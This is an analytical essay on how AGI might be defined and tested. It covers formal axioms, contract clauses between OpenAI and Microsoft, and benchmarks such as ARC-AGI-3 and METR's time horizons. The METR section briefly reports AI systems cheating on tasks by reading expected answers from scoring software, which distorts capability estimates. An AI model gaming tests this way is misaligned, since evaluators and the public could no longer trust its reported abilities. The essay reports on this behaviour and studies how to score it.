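*The Relativity of AGI* (Majumdar, 2026) concludes that "human-level intelligence" is a sociological comparison and can't serve as a theoretical definition, because people differ too much to provide a fixed reference point. The paper adds that people are not general in any formal sense either, since they do well on the tasks their surroundings have prepared them for but fail at large-scale arithmetic.

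These are good reasons to reject the bare phrase, but testers can fill in what is missing, as Burnell and colleagues do with their representative sample of adults. Once testers have measured such a sample, they can calculate its median even though no one in it is good at everything. Critics can still object that a different group would have been a better choice.

### What *The Relativity of AGI* proves

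Majumdar turns the missing details into mathematics. In his framework, an agent *A* is AGI only relative to a family of tasks, a distribution *μ* that gives the probability of each task, a performance measure *Π*, and a budget *B* of computing, memory, time, practice and tool use. The agent has to satisfy nine axioms. Five cover breadth, adaptation, transfer from earlier tasks, combining tasks, and robustness to small changes. The others cover autonomy, benefit from tools, well-calibrated confidence and obedience to constraints. The breadth axiom requires that, for a task *τ* drawn from *μ*,

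P(*Π*(*τ*, *A*; *B*) ≥ *θ*) ≥ 1 − *δ*

Here *θ* is the score that counts as success, and *δ* is the share of tasks on which the agent may fail.

His central claim is that the same agent can be AGI under one distribution of tasks and not under another. Suppose Clerk succeeds at 95% of invoice tasks and 60% of scheduling tasks. If nine in ten of its tasks are invoices and the rest are scheduling, it succeeds 91.5% of the time. If the proportions are reversed, it succeeds 63.5% of the time. With *δ* at 10%, Clerk passes the breadth axiom under the first task mix and fails it under the second.

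Majumdar's proof uses two distributions of one task each, one that the agent does well and one that it does badly. That is an odd setting for a theorem about breadth, and he does not show that the agent also meets axioms such as transfer. But the dependence on the mix of tasks is real, as Clerk's case shows. Requiring success under every possible mix would not solve the problem. Majumdar proves that an agent's worst average over all mixes equals its score on its single worst task, so the agent could never fail at anything, a standard no person could meet.

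He also claims that "arbitrarily small" changes in the task distribution can destroy AGI status. However, his proof replaces a share *η* of the tasks with one that the agent fails, where *η* must be larger than *δ*, the share of failures the axiom allows. If the axiom allows failure on 5% of tasks, the change must affect more than 5% of them, which is not arbitrarily small.

The agent's margin determines how large the change must be. If it already fails on a share *f* of tasks, adding tasks that it always fails breaks the breadth axiom once

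*η* > (*δ* − *f*) / (1 − *f*)

If the failure limit *δ* is 5%, an agent that fails on 1% of tasks can tolerate a change of about 4%, and one that fails on 4% can tolerate about 1%. Only an agent exactly at the limit can be pushed over it by an arbitrarily small change. Testers could publish this margin along with the verdict.

His theorem on robustness contains a similar slip. He concludes that the robustness axiom fails whenever a disturbance does unacceptable harm on any positive share of tasks, but the axiom allows such harm on some share of them. If the limit is 5% of tasks, harm on 1% does not violate the axiom.

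The undecidability result relies on Rice's theorem, a standard result in the theory of computation about what programs do rather than how their code looks. If some programs have a behavioral property and others don't, no program can examine the code of every possible program and always decide correctly whether it has that property. Majumdar argues that being AGI is such a property, so no computable procedure can certify it without error for all agents. An AI system trying to certify itself or its successors would face the same limit.

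Testers in practice attempt much less. They examine one system, they can run it instead of deducing its behaviour from its code, and they accept some risk of error. Rice's theorem also probably does not apply to every case Majumdar has in mind, because it covers programs that may run forever, whereas he admits only agents that stay within a budget. If the budget caps running time and the list of tasks is finite, a tester could in principle run every task and work out the answer.

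Majumdar calls it a category error to predict when AGI will arrive without specifying the tasks and how to score them. That criticism applies to Brockman's remark about the AGI era, but not to a forecast with written criteria or a test that states its tasks, scoring and budget in advance.

### A word that also praises

The philosopher W. B. Gallie argued in 1956 that some concepts are "essentially contested". Such a concept both describes and praises something, so competent people can keep disagreeing about how to apply it without any of them being confused. For example, two people may know the same facts about a country's elections, courts and newspapers and still disagree about whether it is democratic, because they value these things differently.

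Aguilera Briones thinks "general intelligence" fits much of Gallie's description of an essentially contested concept. The term expresses approval, covers many different qualities, and shifts in meaning with new cases. Rival parties know that others dispute it, and use the dispute to their own advantage. Gallie also required the parties to recognise a shared exemplar, and Aguilera Briones leaves open whether they do. He concludes only that nobody should assume more evidence about capabilities will end the dispute by itself.

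The term's history gives some support to this. In 2023 researchers claimed to see "sparks" of artificial general intelligence in GPT-4. Aguilera Briones reports that people largely agreed about what the model had done but argued about whether that counted as general intelligence. Johnson similarly argues that what counts as "economically valuable", a phrase in the OpenAI charter's definition, depends on wages, regulation and what a society chooses to reward. She also objects that the phrase puts productivity above care, ethical judgment and democratic reasoning, and more benchmark results would not answer that objection.

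But evidence can settle whether a system meets a particular definition. GPT-5 did not reach an AGI Score of 100%, regardless of anyone's values. Evidence could also make the choice of definition less important. If a system met the charter's definition on its strictest reading, got full marks on all ten abilities and learned new skills as efficiently as people do, anyone who still denied it was AGI would need a new definition. The dispute is hardest to end while the existing definitions lead to different answers, as they did for the systems of 2024 and 2025.

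However, the choice between definitions depends on what people want the verdict for, not on evidence. Contracts and early warnings already call for different thresholds, and Aguilera Briones adds two more uses. People who only want a common vocabulary can tolerate vagueness, while forecasters want a definition they can connect to measurable trends. Several thresholds could therefore coexist, each for its own purpose.

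### Declaring AGI, or dropping the word

People who say AGI is already here argue that practical ability should count for more than resemblance to a human mind. If a system produces expert work across a wide range of paid jobs, further tests of its memory or its skill at unfamiliar puzzles can look like an excuse not to call it AGI. They see the strict definitions as new requirements added after systems met the earlier ones.

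Aguilera Briones treats this as a legitimate argument for a performance-based definition, and says its supporters should make that argument openly. His main objection is that the person making the claim usually chooses the tasks, and can choose ones the system does well. The claim also needs a threshold to establish when AGI arrived. Business Standard reports that Huang already thought in March 2026 that AGI had effectively arrived, six months before he said it had arrived with Astra. Without a stated threshold, nobody can tell which date is right or what Astra added.

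Others would rather do without the term. Altman called it "not a super useful term" in August 2025, according to The Decoder. Later that year, he and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, set a goal of building a fully autonomous AI researcher by March 2028. They said they would "define what that means" at that point instead of trying to satisfy everyone with a definition of AGI. Some academics also argue against any single threshold, a position Aguilera Briones includes in his comparison. They hold that disagreement about AGI reflects real conflicts over which abilities and futures are worth pursuing, and that an agreed definition would only hide those conflicts.

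A narrower goal, such as an "autonomous researcher", is easier to test than AGI, which is a good reason to prefer it, but someone still has to define it. The definition must settle, for example, whether a system qualifies if a person has to choose its research question or check its results. If OpenAI writes the definition only when the system is ready, it can fit the definition to what it has built.

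### Judging a definition and its author

Aguilera Briones designed a procedure for deciding whether a definition is fit to support public verdicts, which he calls DAF-AGI. It has five criteria, each with a rating of low, partial or high:

- **Testability:** competent people could apply a test or measurement and agree on the result.
- **Breadth:** the definition requires ability across different domains, and nobody can pick the domains to suit a system.
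- **Autonomy:** the definition makes clear whether a system has to act on its own. Either answer is acceptable.
- **Comparison:** the definition specifies the people or other standard that a system has to match.
- **Stability:** results keep their meaning over time, and revisions do not apply to results that are already known.

He rated five kinds of definition, using one example of each:

| Definition | Testability | Breadth | Autonomy | Comparison | Stability |
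|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outperforms people on many tasks | Partial | Low | Low | Low | Low |
| OpenAI's charter | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial |
| Levels of AGI | Partial | High | High | Partial | Partial |
| AGI Score | High | High | Partial | High | Partial |
| Efficient learning (ARC-AGI) | High | High | Partial | High | Partial |

The definition that most easily supports a claim of AGI is rated lowest, but some of the high ratings look generous. Chollet's definition gets the top rating for testability even though it sets no threshold, because the rule accepts a method of measurement instead. The AGI Score gets a high rating for comparison, although its points are not based on measurements of a group of people.

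The procedure also includes an unrated governance audit. It records who wrote the definition, who gains from the verdict, who certifies that a system has met the definition, whether outsiders can check or appeal, and who can revise the definition. Aguilera Briones stresses that a financial interest doesn't make a definition false. He keeps the audit separate so that a definition's technical quality doesn't distract from an interested party's control over it.

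The audit finds very little when applied to the statements of September 2026. Brockman is president of the company that built Astra, and Huang runs one of its major partners, so both had a stake in the claim. They had no written criteria for anyone to certify, appeal against or revise. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, doctoral researchers at Stanford, criticised OpenAI for quietly changing some of the published results supporting the claim after the launch. Live Science reports that OpenAI cut Astra's stated rate of hallucination, or made-up information, from 4.2% to 2.0% and then changed it back.

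Written thresholds can also leave control with a party that has a stake in the result. OpenAI writes the thresholds in its safety framework, and its own leaders make the final decision on whether a model has crossed them. Anthropic certifies its own models under its equivalent policy, though Aguilera Briones credits it with a public record of changes and a stated aim of independent review.

Aguilera Briones acknowledges that nobody has tested whether other raters would agree with him, and that he would benefit professionally if institutions adopted his wider research programme. The audit is useful even to someone who rejects his ratings, because its questions have factual answers.

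### The AGI clause between OpenAI and Microsoft

When Microsoft first invested in OpenAI in 2019, OpenAI said it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to pay for its research. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) describes the arrangement that followed and lasted for years, under which Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI achieved AGI.

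The charter's definition was too loose for a contract. The 2023 agreement reportedly used a threshold of $100 billion in profits instead, which was the most that OpenAI's earliest investors, including Microsoft, could receive. This made it closer to a condition for paying off investors than a measure of intelligence. Somebody would still have had to judge whether it had been met, because the reported condition was the ability to generate those profits, whether or not OpenAI had earned them yet.

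Before October 2025, OpenAI alone could decide when it had reached AGI, according to Fortune (2025). Microsoft reportedly worried that OpenAI, which could gain from declaring AGI, would do so too early.

Under a new agreement that Microsoft (2025) announced on 28 October, OpenAI would still declare AGI, but an independent panel of experts would have to verify the declaration. This gave Microsoft some protection if OpenAI declared AGI too early. It did less to address the possibility that OpenAI would reach AGI without declaring it, because in the published terms the panel acted only after a declaration. As The Decoder pointed out in *Microsoft and OpenAI set their own rules for AGI*, the companies did not say who would sit on the panel, what criteria it would use or what AGI meant.

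A definition did exist in private. On 27 February 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a joint statement with Microsoft saying that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for determining it had not changed. Two months later, Microsoft (2026) and OpenAI (2026) announced an amendment that does not mention AGI or the panel at all. These are the disclosed terms:

| | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
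| Microsoft's rights to models and products | Through 2032, exclusive until AGI | Through 2032, not exclusive |
| Microsoft's rights to confidential research methods | Until the panel verifies AGI or through 2030, whichever comes first | Not mentioned |
| OpenAI's revenue share payments to Microsoft | Until the panel verifies AGI | Through 2030, up to a cap |
| Cloud services that can offer OpenAI's models through its programming interface | Only Microsoft's Azure until AGI | Any |
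| Who decides that AGI exists | OpenAI declares, the panel verifies | Not mentioned |

The April statement says that the revenue share payments are "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", so Willison concludes that the AGI clause is dead. He is probably right about its main commercial effects, since the payments now depend on a date and a cap, which an accountant can check. It is less clear whether the panel still has any function. Under the October agreement, Microsoft's access to research methods depended on the panel's decision, and the April statement doesn't say what happened to that term. The companies have not explained why they made the change, so the amendment does not show that they found AGI impossible to define.

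OpenAI and Microsoft could renegotiate their threshold because both were parties to the contract. Most governments have no such say when they adopt definitions and benchmarks that foreign laboratories wrote and can revise. Aguilera Briones recommends that governments at least employ people who can examine an imported threshold, document where it fails to serve the public and refuse later revisions. He argues that this would cost governments less than building their own computing capacity and would not require them to write their own definition.

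## Tests that could signal general ability

Researchers and companies have proposed four main kinds of test for whether a system meets a threshold for AGI. They measure how the system learns in an unfamiliar environment, how long a task it can finish, how well it does paid work, and how it handles tasks chosen after it was built. Each leaves out something that most definitions of AGI require.

### Learning in an unfamiliar environment

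ARC-AGI-3 is a collection of small turn-based games that come without instructions. The system has to try things, notice what changes, guess the goal and plan how to reach it. In one game, it has to get through a maze with guards and moving patrols. The games assume only "core knowledge", basic ideas, such as those about objects and numbers, that people have without schooling, so knowing a lot of facts should not help much.

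ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* defines AGI as the ability to "acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can". ARC Prize therefore measures efficiency in the games by the number of actions a player takes. Before the launch, about 500 members of the public, whom ARC Prize did not select for skill at puzzles, played the games. The human baseline for each level is the median number of actions among the players who completed it.

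If the median successful player finishes a level in 40 actions, a system that finishes it in 30 has learned it from less experience, while one that needs 400 has probably tried almost everything.

Astra scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another. In a run with the second harness, it used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. Its notes suggest that it did this partly by reducing each game to a few rules and recording positions, controls and ordered plans in a shorthand it made up as it played.

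The best recent AI systems tend to play about as efficiently as people once they understand a game, so their main difficulty is understanding it. Systems that search by brute force may solve a game but still need far more exploration than a person. ARC Prize had expected this difference in efficiency to keep separating AI from people.

These results are good evidence that Astra can work out the rules of a small, unfamiliar world from little experience, but weaker evidence of how it compares with a typical person. The median for each level excludes players who gave up on it, which makes the human baseline more demanding. The often-repeated statement that humans can solve 100% of the games means, according to R&D World, that human testing showed every game to be solvable. An average player may have solved far fewer, so comparing Astra's 99.9% with a human 100% is misleading.

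Counting actions also leaves out thinking, because a system can compute for a long time between two moves without adding to its count.

The games are also much simpler than most situations in which people learn. The same action in the same state always has the same result, the goals are fixed, and no other person misleads the player. A high score also does not show that the system would remember the game a week later. Toby Walsh told Information Age that ARC-AGI-3 measures "fluid intelligence and adaptive efficiency", which he considers a very specific part of AGI.

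### How long a task a system can finish

Recent approaches to testing general intelligence include measuring how long an AI system can work on its own, according to the AGI Society. The best-known measure is the 50% time horizon, from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR gives a system tasks, mostly in software, and estimates how long each would take a skilled person. The 50% time horizon is the length of task that the system has a 50% chance of completing. Task length is measured by the person's time, so a system with a four-hour horizon might finish a four-hour task in ten minutes.

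Systems generally succeed less often as tasks get longer. METR fits a logistic curve to this decline, using the logarithm of the human time. One way to write the curve is

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t* / *h*)^*k*)

Here *t* is the time a skilled person needs for a task, *h* is the 50% time horizon, meaning the value of *t* at which the system succeeds half the time, and *k* controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. With a horizon of four hours and *k* = 1, the system succeeds at 80% of one-hour tasks, 50% of four-hour tasks and 20% of 16-hour tasks. For an employer who needs work to be right 80% of the time, the same system's horizon is therefore one hour.

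In its January 2026 table, METR listed time horizons of 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 and 214 minutes for GPT-5. A correction that March lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%. By May, METR estimated that Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, had a time horizon of at least 16 hours, but it considers values above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks.

To locate the 50% point, METR needs tasks that the system fails about half the time. If the system succeeds at most of the longest tasks, the curve has to extend past all the data, and small differences in results greatly change the estimated horizon. In an invented example, a test's ten longest tasks each last 16 hours, and *k* is still 1. A curve fitted to these ten tasks alone gives a horizon of 64 hours for a system that completes eight and 144 hours for one that completes nine, so one extra success more than doubles the estimate.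 A real fit also uses the shorter tasks, but they can't show where a very able system begins to fail.

Cheating causes a similar problem. A system might, for example, find the expected answer in the scoring software instead of doing the task. Suppose it completes four of the ten 16-hour tasks honestly, fails two and cheats on four. The estimated horizon then depends on how the tester counts the four cheated tasks:

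| Treatment of the cheated tasks | Success rate | Estimated horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 4 of 10 | 10.7 hours |
| Leave them out | 4 of 6 | 32 hours |
| Count them as successes | 8 of 10 | 64 hours |

METR's June 2026 estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol depended on how it scored cheating, and METR did not consider the figures robust. None of the three ways to score a cheated task is clearly right. Counting it as a failure is unfair to a system that could have done the task honestly, while counting it as a success gives credit for work the system did not do. Leaving it out favours the system if it cheats mainly on tasks that are too hard for it.

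METR's time-horizon measure has no threshold for AGI, but one could be set at tasks that take a skilled person a month. Reaching it would be strong evidence that a system can pursue a goal through a long project without help. It would not show whether the system can do this outside software, where instructions are often vague and nobody has written a program to check the result. Even within software, a system with a one-month horizon would fail half of all one-month tasks, so the threshold would also need to include a required success rate.

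### Doing paid work

OpenAI published GDPval in September 2025 to test AI on economically valuable tasks from 44 occupations. The system receives a request, often with reference files, and has to produce what a professional would hand in, such as a report or a spreadsheet. Experienced professionals then compare the result with another professional's work, without knowing which is which. A system that won half of these comparisons would be doing about as well as the professionals who did the same tasks.

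GDPval comes closer than any other test OpenAI runs to the definition of AGI in the company's charter, according to Tech Trenches' *OpenAI Changed the AGI Deal. Then Declared the Era* (2026). Yet OpenAI gave no GDPval score for Astra in its announcement or in the system card, the technical document released with the model. Tech Trenches accepts that the missing score is not evidence enough to rule out AGI. It also accepts that a high score would not have proved AGI, because GDPval consists of single tasks, while people hold jobs for months.

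Artificial Analysis runs its own version, GDPval-AA v2. Live Science reports that Astra ranked much lower on it than GPT-5.6 Sol had. A lower rank doesn't necessarily mean worse work, because rank also depends on which competitors are included. The result is still awkward for anyone who bases a claim of AGI on the charter.

The Remote Labor Index tests AI systems on whole freelance projects instead of single tasks, and evaluators judge whether a reasonable client would accept the finished work. This standard is stricter because a project that is nine-tenths complete may be worth nothing to the client.

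Other tests examine whether a system can use software as an office worker does. In OSWorld 2.0 it operates a computer. In Agents' Last Exam it does complex professional tasks in real software, and in AutomationBench it carries out business workflows that run across several applications. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* argues that such tasks bear on AGI because the system has to keep a goal in mind through many decisions and corrections. These are OpenAI's own results:

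| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| OSWorld 2.0 | 65.7% | 72.6% |
| Agents' Last Exam | 53.6% | 59.3% |
| AutomationBench | 18.1% | 41.4% |

OpenAI estimated from simulations that Astra was also faster, needing about 40 minutes for an OSWorld 2.0 task, compared with about 75 for Sol. In *AI is now superior to humans*, a column on the launch, the journalist Arthur Goldstuck concludes that Astra is advancing fastest at doing things on a computer, the area most relevant to replacing human work. He adds that ordinary users may experience this as AGI, although it is not the same thing.

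Astra's lowest score in the table, 41.4%, would mean a lot of supervision. If the town council gave Clerk its workflows and Clerk completed two in five, somebody would have to check all of them to find out which ones were completed. But people make mistakes in unfamiliar software too. Without office workers' scores on the same tasks under the same time limits, we can't tell from these percentages whether Astra is above or below the human level.

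Even a perfect score would not show that a system can do a whole job. Test designers need tasks that can be supplied as files and scored afterwards, which excludes work such as calming an angry customer or noticing that two managers have given conflicting orders. Mistakes also accumulate over a working week. If Clerk does 20 tasks a week, each correctly 95% of the time, and its errors are independent, it will complete only 36% of weeks without an error. Employers will tolerate some errors if the system finds and corrects them, so a test of work should give it the chance to do so.

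### Tasks chosen after the system is built

The benchmarks described so far fix their tasks in advance. In *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence* (2026), the AI researcher Andrew Ng argues that developers therefore end up tuning their models to published tests, at least indirectly, and that any fixed set of tasks covers only a small part of intelligence. He proposes a "Turing-AGI Test" in which a judge designs the task and keeps it secret until the test begins.

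The test subject is either an AI system or a skilled professional. Each gets a computer with internet access, a web browser and video call software, much as a remote worker would. The judge designs an experience lasting several days. For example, the subject might first train as a call-centre operator, then take calls and receive feedback. The AI passes if it does the work as well as the skilled professional.

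Ng keeps one feature of Alan Turing's original test, the judge's freedom to choose how to test the computer. He rejects Turing's pass condition, which is that the computer convinces a human judge over text chat that it is a person. The Loebner Prize, a competition that ran the Turing Test, showed that a program could gain more by imitating human typing errors than by being intelligent. Success at work is harder to fake in this way and closer to what the public expects of AGI.

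Another advantage of Ng's format is that the human takes the same test as the system, so the comparison needs no separate baseline. The several days of training and feedback also require the kind of memory for which GPT-4 and GPT-5 scored zero in the AGI Score.

But his short proposal does not say how many jobs a system must pass. One successful week in a call centre shows that the system can learn call-centre work. A system that can learn 70% of jobs has a 70% chance of passing a test on one randomly chosen job, but a 17% chance of passing five such tests. A serious version would therefore need several jobs, chosen by somebody other than the developer, because a friendly judge could pick jobs that suit the system.

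Ng would welcome a competition that every system failed. He thinks inflated claims of AGI mislead students about what to study and executives about what to fund, and that a clear failure would correct those claims.

Goldstuck proposed a much cheaper test for Astra. OpenAI could have given Astra the launch documents and let it answer the reporters' questions itself. The reporters would have chosen their questions on the spot, so this test has some of the benefit of Ng's, but it covers only one task and has no scoring rule.

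The ten Marcus–Brundage tasks come from a bet. Marcus and Brundage, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, agreed that an AI able to do eight of them would be strong evidence for the "general" in AGI. Gary Marcus is a scientist and a well-known sceptic of generative AI, and Miles Brundage is a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. If AI can do eight by the end of 2027, Marcus gives $2,000 to charity. Otherwise Brundage gives $20,000. They expect four of the tasks of ordinary adults and two of experts, and the remaining four are at the limit of what the most proficient people can do:

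| Level | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Ordinary adults | Follow a new film and explain its plot; do the same for a new novel; write short biographies and obituaries without made-up facts; learn the basics of almost any new video game within hours |
| Experts | Write persuasive legal briefs without invented cases; write more than 10,000 lines of code without bugs |
| The most proficient people | Write books worthy of a Pulitzer Prize; write screenplays worthy of an Oscar; make scientific discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize; turn mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check |

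The list has been public since December 2024, so developers can prepare for each type of task, but not for the particular film, novel or game, which has to be new to the system. A panel that both men accept will judge the results and can take months to do so.

The rules test what is technically possible more than what a product does for its users. They allow some tailoring to each task, but not ten completely separate systems. The judges can assume about $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of work for a single task, and can credit AI with a task that nobody has tried if they think it was feasible. A council that bought Clerk could not spend ten person-weeks preparing it for each new duty.

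The threshold of eight is hard to interpret. Only six tasks fall below the highest level, so a system that matched ordinary adults and experts on all six would still fail unless it also completed two of the hardest four. A reader who commented on the bet objected that producing prize-worthy books, screenplays and discoveries is closer to superintelligence than to AGI. A system could also pass with eight tasks while being unable to follow a film or a novel, which almost any adult can do. The list would be a better test of human-level ability if the ordinary tasks were compulsory and the prize-worthy ones optional.

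### How quickly recent tests saturated

Several tests that looked very hard when they came out lasted about a year or less:

| Benchmark | Earlier best score | Later best score |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2 | 24% (2025) | 85% (June 2026) |
| ARC-AGI-3 | 0.50% (spring 2026) | 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the harness (September 2026) |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | About 5% (July 2025) | 97.6% (September 2026) |

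The pairs of scores are not perfectly comparable. For example, the two ARC-AGI-2 scores come from different kinds of entrant. On FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, the best system at launch solved about 5% of the original 50, according to the technology outlet QbitAI. Epoch AI, which runs the benchmark, later corrected faulty problems and reduced the set to 43, and Astra scored 97.6% on the corrected set. None of these differences could explain most of the rise in scores.

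ARC-AGI-3 is the most striking case because its designers said in advance how they would interpret a rise in scores. In spring 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had the top score, 0.50%, according to R&D World. Chollet said at the time that any rapid improvement would represent real progress towards AGI, Semafor reports in *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives*. The headline is a stronger claim than Chollet's. Claude Opus 5 reached about 30% in July, and Astra's results followed on 3 September.

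ARC Prize called the result a major milestone. It had said when it launched the benchmark that saturation would not prove AGI, so it was not changing its standard when it declined to declare AGI in September. It is now considering how to test open-ended innovation and systems that improve themselves. A test that saturates in half a year can provide one useful warning that abilities are changing fast, but it can't measure how far a system exceeds the test's upper limit.

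### What a failure and a pass can prove

Failing a single test can refute a claim of AGI if the definition requires the ability tested, but passing one can't establish the claim, because the system may lack something else the definition requires. For example, a pocket calculator would get full marks in an arithmetic exam but has no general ability.

Failing at something few people could do, such as writing an Oscar-worthy screenplay, doesn't show whether a system has reached the human level. The tester also has to rule out other causes of failure, such as bad luck, a faulty question, missing tools, or a refusal triggered by the system's safeguards.

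Failing a test can be stronger evidence than passing it, even when neither result is decisive. For example, if a true AGI would pass a test 95% of the time and a well-prepared narrower system would pass it 50% of the time, then a pass is 1.9 times as likely from the AGI, while a failure is ten times as likely from the narrower system. These numbers are invented, but the imbalance appears whenever a test is easy for an AGI and narrower systems also have a fair chance of passing it.

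A low threshold can contribute a lot to a finding that AGI has arrived. In *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, the consultancy Forrester cites the rapid solution of ARC-AGI-3 as a sign that the first of four stages of AGI is arriving. It defines this stage as AI that acts effectively within a specific domain under close supervision. Under nearly every definition described earlier, such a system would be useful but not general, because those definitions require ability across many domains.

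Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus take the opposite position in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*. They argue that people who announce AGI confuse high benchmark scores, which developers can often game, with flexibility in the real world. This is a good objection to treating a score as proof, but scores still matter, because a score of 0.50% on ARC-AGI-3 would have badly damaged the claim that Astra is AGI.

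### The strongest combination

Passing several tests is better evidence of AGI than passing one, provided that a narrower system would fail them for different reasons. If, hypothetically, a true AGI had a 95% chance of passing each of four independent tests and a narrower system had a 50% chance, the AGI would pass all four 81% of the time and the narrower system 6% of the time, a ratio of about 13. But if the narrower system relied on one trick that worked on either all four tests or none, it would pass them all half the time, and the ratio would drop to 1.6. Four benchmarks made of similar puzzles would probably be closer to this second case.

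The best combination of tests would therefore cover different weaknesses. Ng's format is a good base because it includes learning, work and feedback. Independent judges could draw five or more occupations at random from a broad list and write new tasks for each. The system and a skilled person new to the job would receive the same training, and both would then do the work. One project should take several weeks, to test whether the system can pursue a distant goal. The judges should also return the system to an earlier job after a break, without repeating the training, to test what it remembers. Newly made games like those in ARC-AGI-3 would also test how well the system learns when professional knowledge is of little help.

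The same deployed system would have to take every part, which AGI.CLOCK's rule does not require. Each part would also need its own minimum score. Even the true AGI in the example fails at least one of the four tests 19% of the time, so the judges should allow a second attempt with new tasks.

No such combination would prove that a system can do everything a person can, but sceptics would then need to name an ability that the definition requires and the tests left out.

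### Proposed tests and the evidence on Astra

The AGI Society compared Astra with a long list of proposed tests, and Astra's results fall well short of that combination. ARC Prize independently tested Astra on ARC-AGI-3. Most of the other direct results are scores that OpenAI reported on benchmarks of mathematics, computer use and professional work, such as those above. The society notes that nobody has directly evaluated Astra on some of the proposed dimensions of general intelligence.

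Some of the gaps are in tests of conversation and creativity. The society cites only "prior GPT evidence", which comes from earlier models, for both Turing's test and the Lovelace Test. In the Lovelace Test, a system must produce something its designers cannot explain from how they built it. Evidence from an older model is a reasonable guide to a newer one, but Astra did worse than its predecessor in several of Artificial Analysis's tests, so an ability can weaken between versions.

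Other tests require a body. Scientific American describes the "coffee test", often attributed to Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, in which a machine must enter a stranger's home and make coffee. In the Robot Student Test, a machine enrols at a university and earns a degree as human students do. The results the society sets out for Astra include neither test, which matters only under definitions that include physical tasks.

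The Employment Test, by the computer scientist Nils Nilsson, measures whether machines can do the jobs people are paid to do. This is close to the definition of AGI in OpenAI's charter. Astra's scores on sample office tasks cover only a small part of the test. Nobody appears to have tested Astra with Ng's Turing-AGI Test.

The panel has not ruled on the Marcus–Brundage tasks, but Marcus thought that Astra might manage one or two of the ten, according to Diario TI's *Jensen Huang afirma que Astra de OpenAI marca la llegada* (2026). His estimate is no substitute for a test, because he is one of the two parties to the bet and a critic of Huang's claim. Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 are relevant to the video-game task, although real video games are far more varied.

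Mathematics offers a more direct comparison. In September 2026, OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion. The AGI Society reports that a more capable internal model produced the proof and Astra then converted it into a form a computer could check. If independent mathematicians confirm the proof, the discovery will count as evidence about the internal model, and Astra's part will resemble the tenth task on the list. Passing that task requires converting 20 out of 20 papers from different areas of mathematics into such a form.

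## What exactly is tested: model, harness, tools and budget

The Navier–Stokes proof shows how easily people can credit a result to the wrong model. A model's score also depends on the harness, tools and budget it had during the test, so a threshold has to state which system it applies to. Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3 are the clearest example of this dependence.

### Two scores for one model

ARC Prize tested Astra on its semi-private games, which it sends to AI companies' servers during a test but does not publish. It used two harnesses, which differ in how much of the model's earlier work the model can still use when choosing its next action.

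With the Standard harness, Astra could carry forward only the notes it chose to write down, not its private reasoning, the text a model produces before its visible answer. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes how this affected GPT-5.6 Sol in July. Sol could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again at every step. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters.

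The Provider Adapter harness keeps the model's private reasoning from one step to the next, in a form that ARC Prize cannot read. It also uses compaction, which replaces the older parts of a conversation with a summary when the conversation gets too long.

ARC Prize ran Astra with each harness at six levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model thinks before it acts. Costs are to the nearest thousand dollars:

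| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |

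The two well-known scores, 62.7% and 99.9%, are the best results with each harness, but they come from different effort levels. When both harnesses use the same effort level, the gap is 36 percentage points at max and 45 at high. The Provider Adapter was also cheaper at every level.

Even with reasoning effort set to none, Astra scored 96.7% with the Provider Adapter, 34 points more than its best score with the Standard harness. What the model kept between steps therefore mattered much more than its reasoning effort at each step. The results do not separate the effect of preserved reasoning from that of compaction. With effort set to none, there was presumably little reasoning to preserve, so compaction may have accounted for much of the gain at that setting.

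### Which score counts

The best argument for using the 62.7% score is that it allows a fair comparison between models, because the Standard harness gives every model the same simple interface. GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 7.8% with that harness. Many news reports compared the 7.8% with Astra's 99.9%. *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, published by the technology site TNW, acknowledges that the site's own launch coverage did this too. With the Standard harness for both models, the rise is from 7.8% to 62.7%, which is still very large.

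ARC Prize also believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games under the Standard conditions. The Decoder reports that ARC Prize wants the benchmark to measure the intelligence of the model, not that of the people who built a system around it. In a test with Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 with a hand-built harness scored 97.1% on a game that the harness's builders knew and 0% on an unfamiliar one.

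This is a good reason to exclude harnesses made for particular games, but the Provider Adapter isn't one of them. François Chollet drew this distinction in July, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. He ruled out harnesses that were built to solve the benchmark or contained knowledge of its format. He accepted general settings that any customer could use and that weren't developed for ARC-AGI-3.

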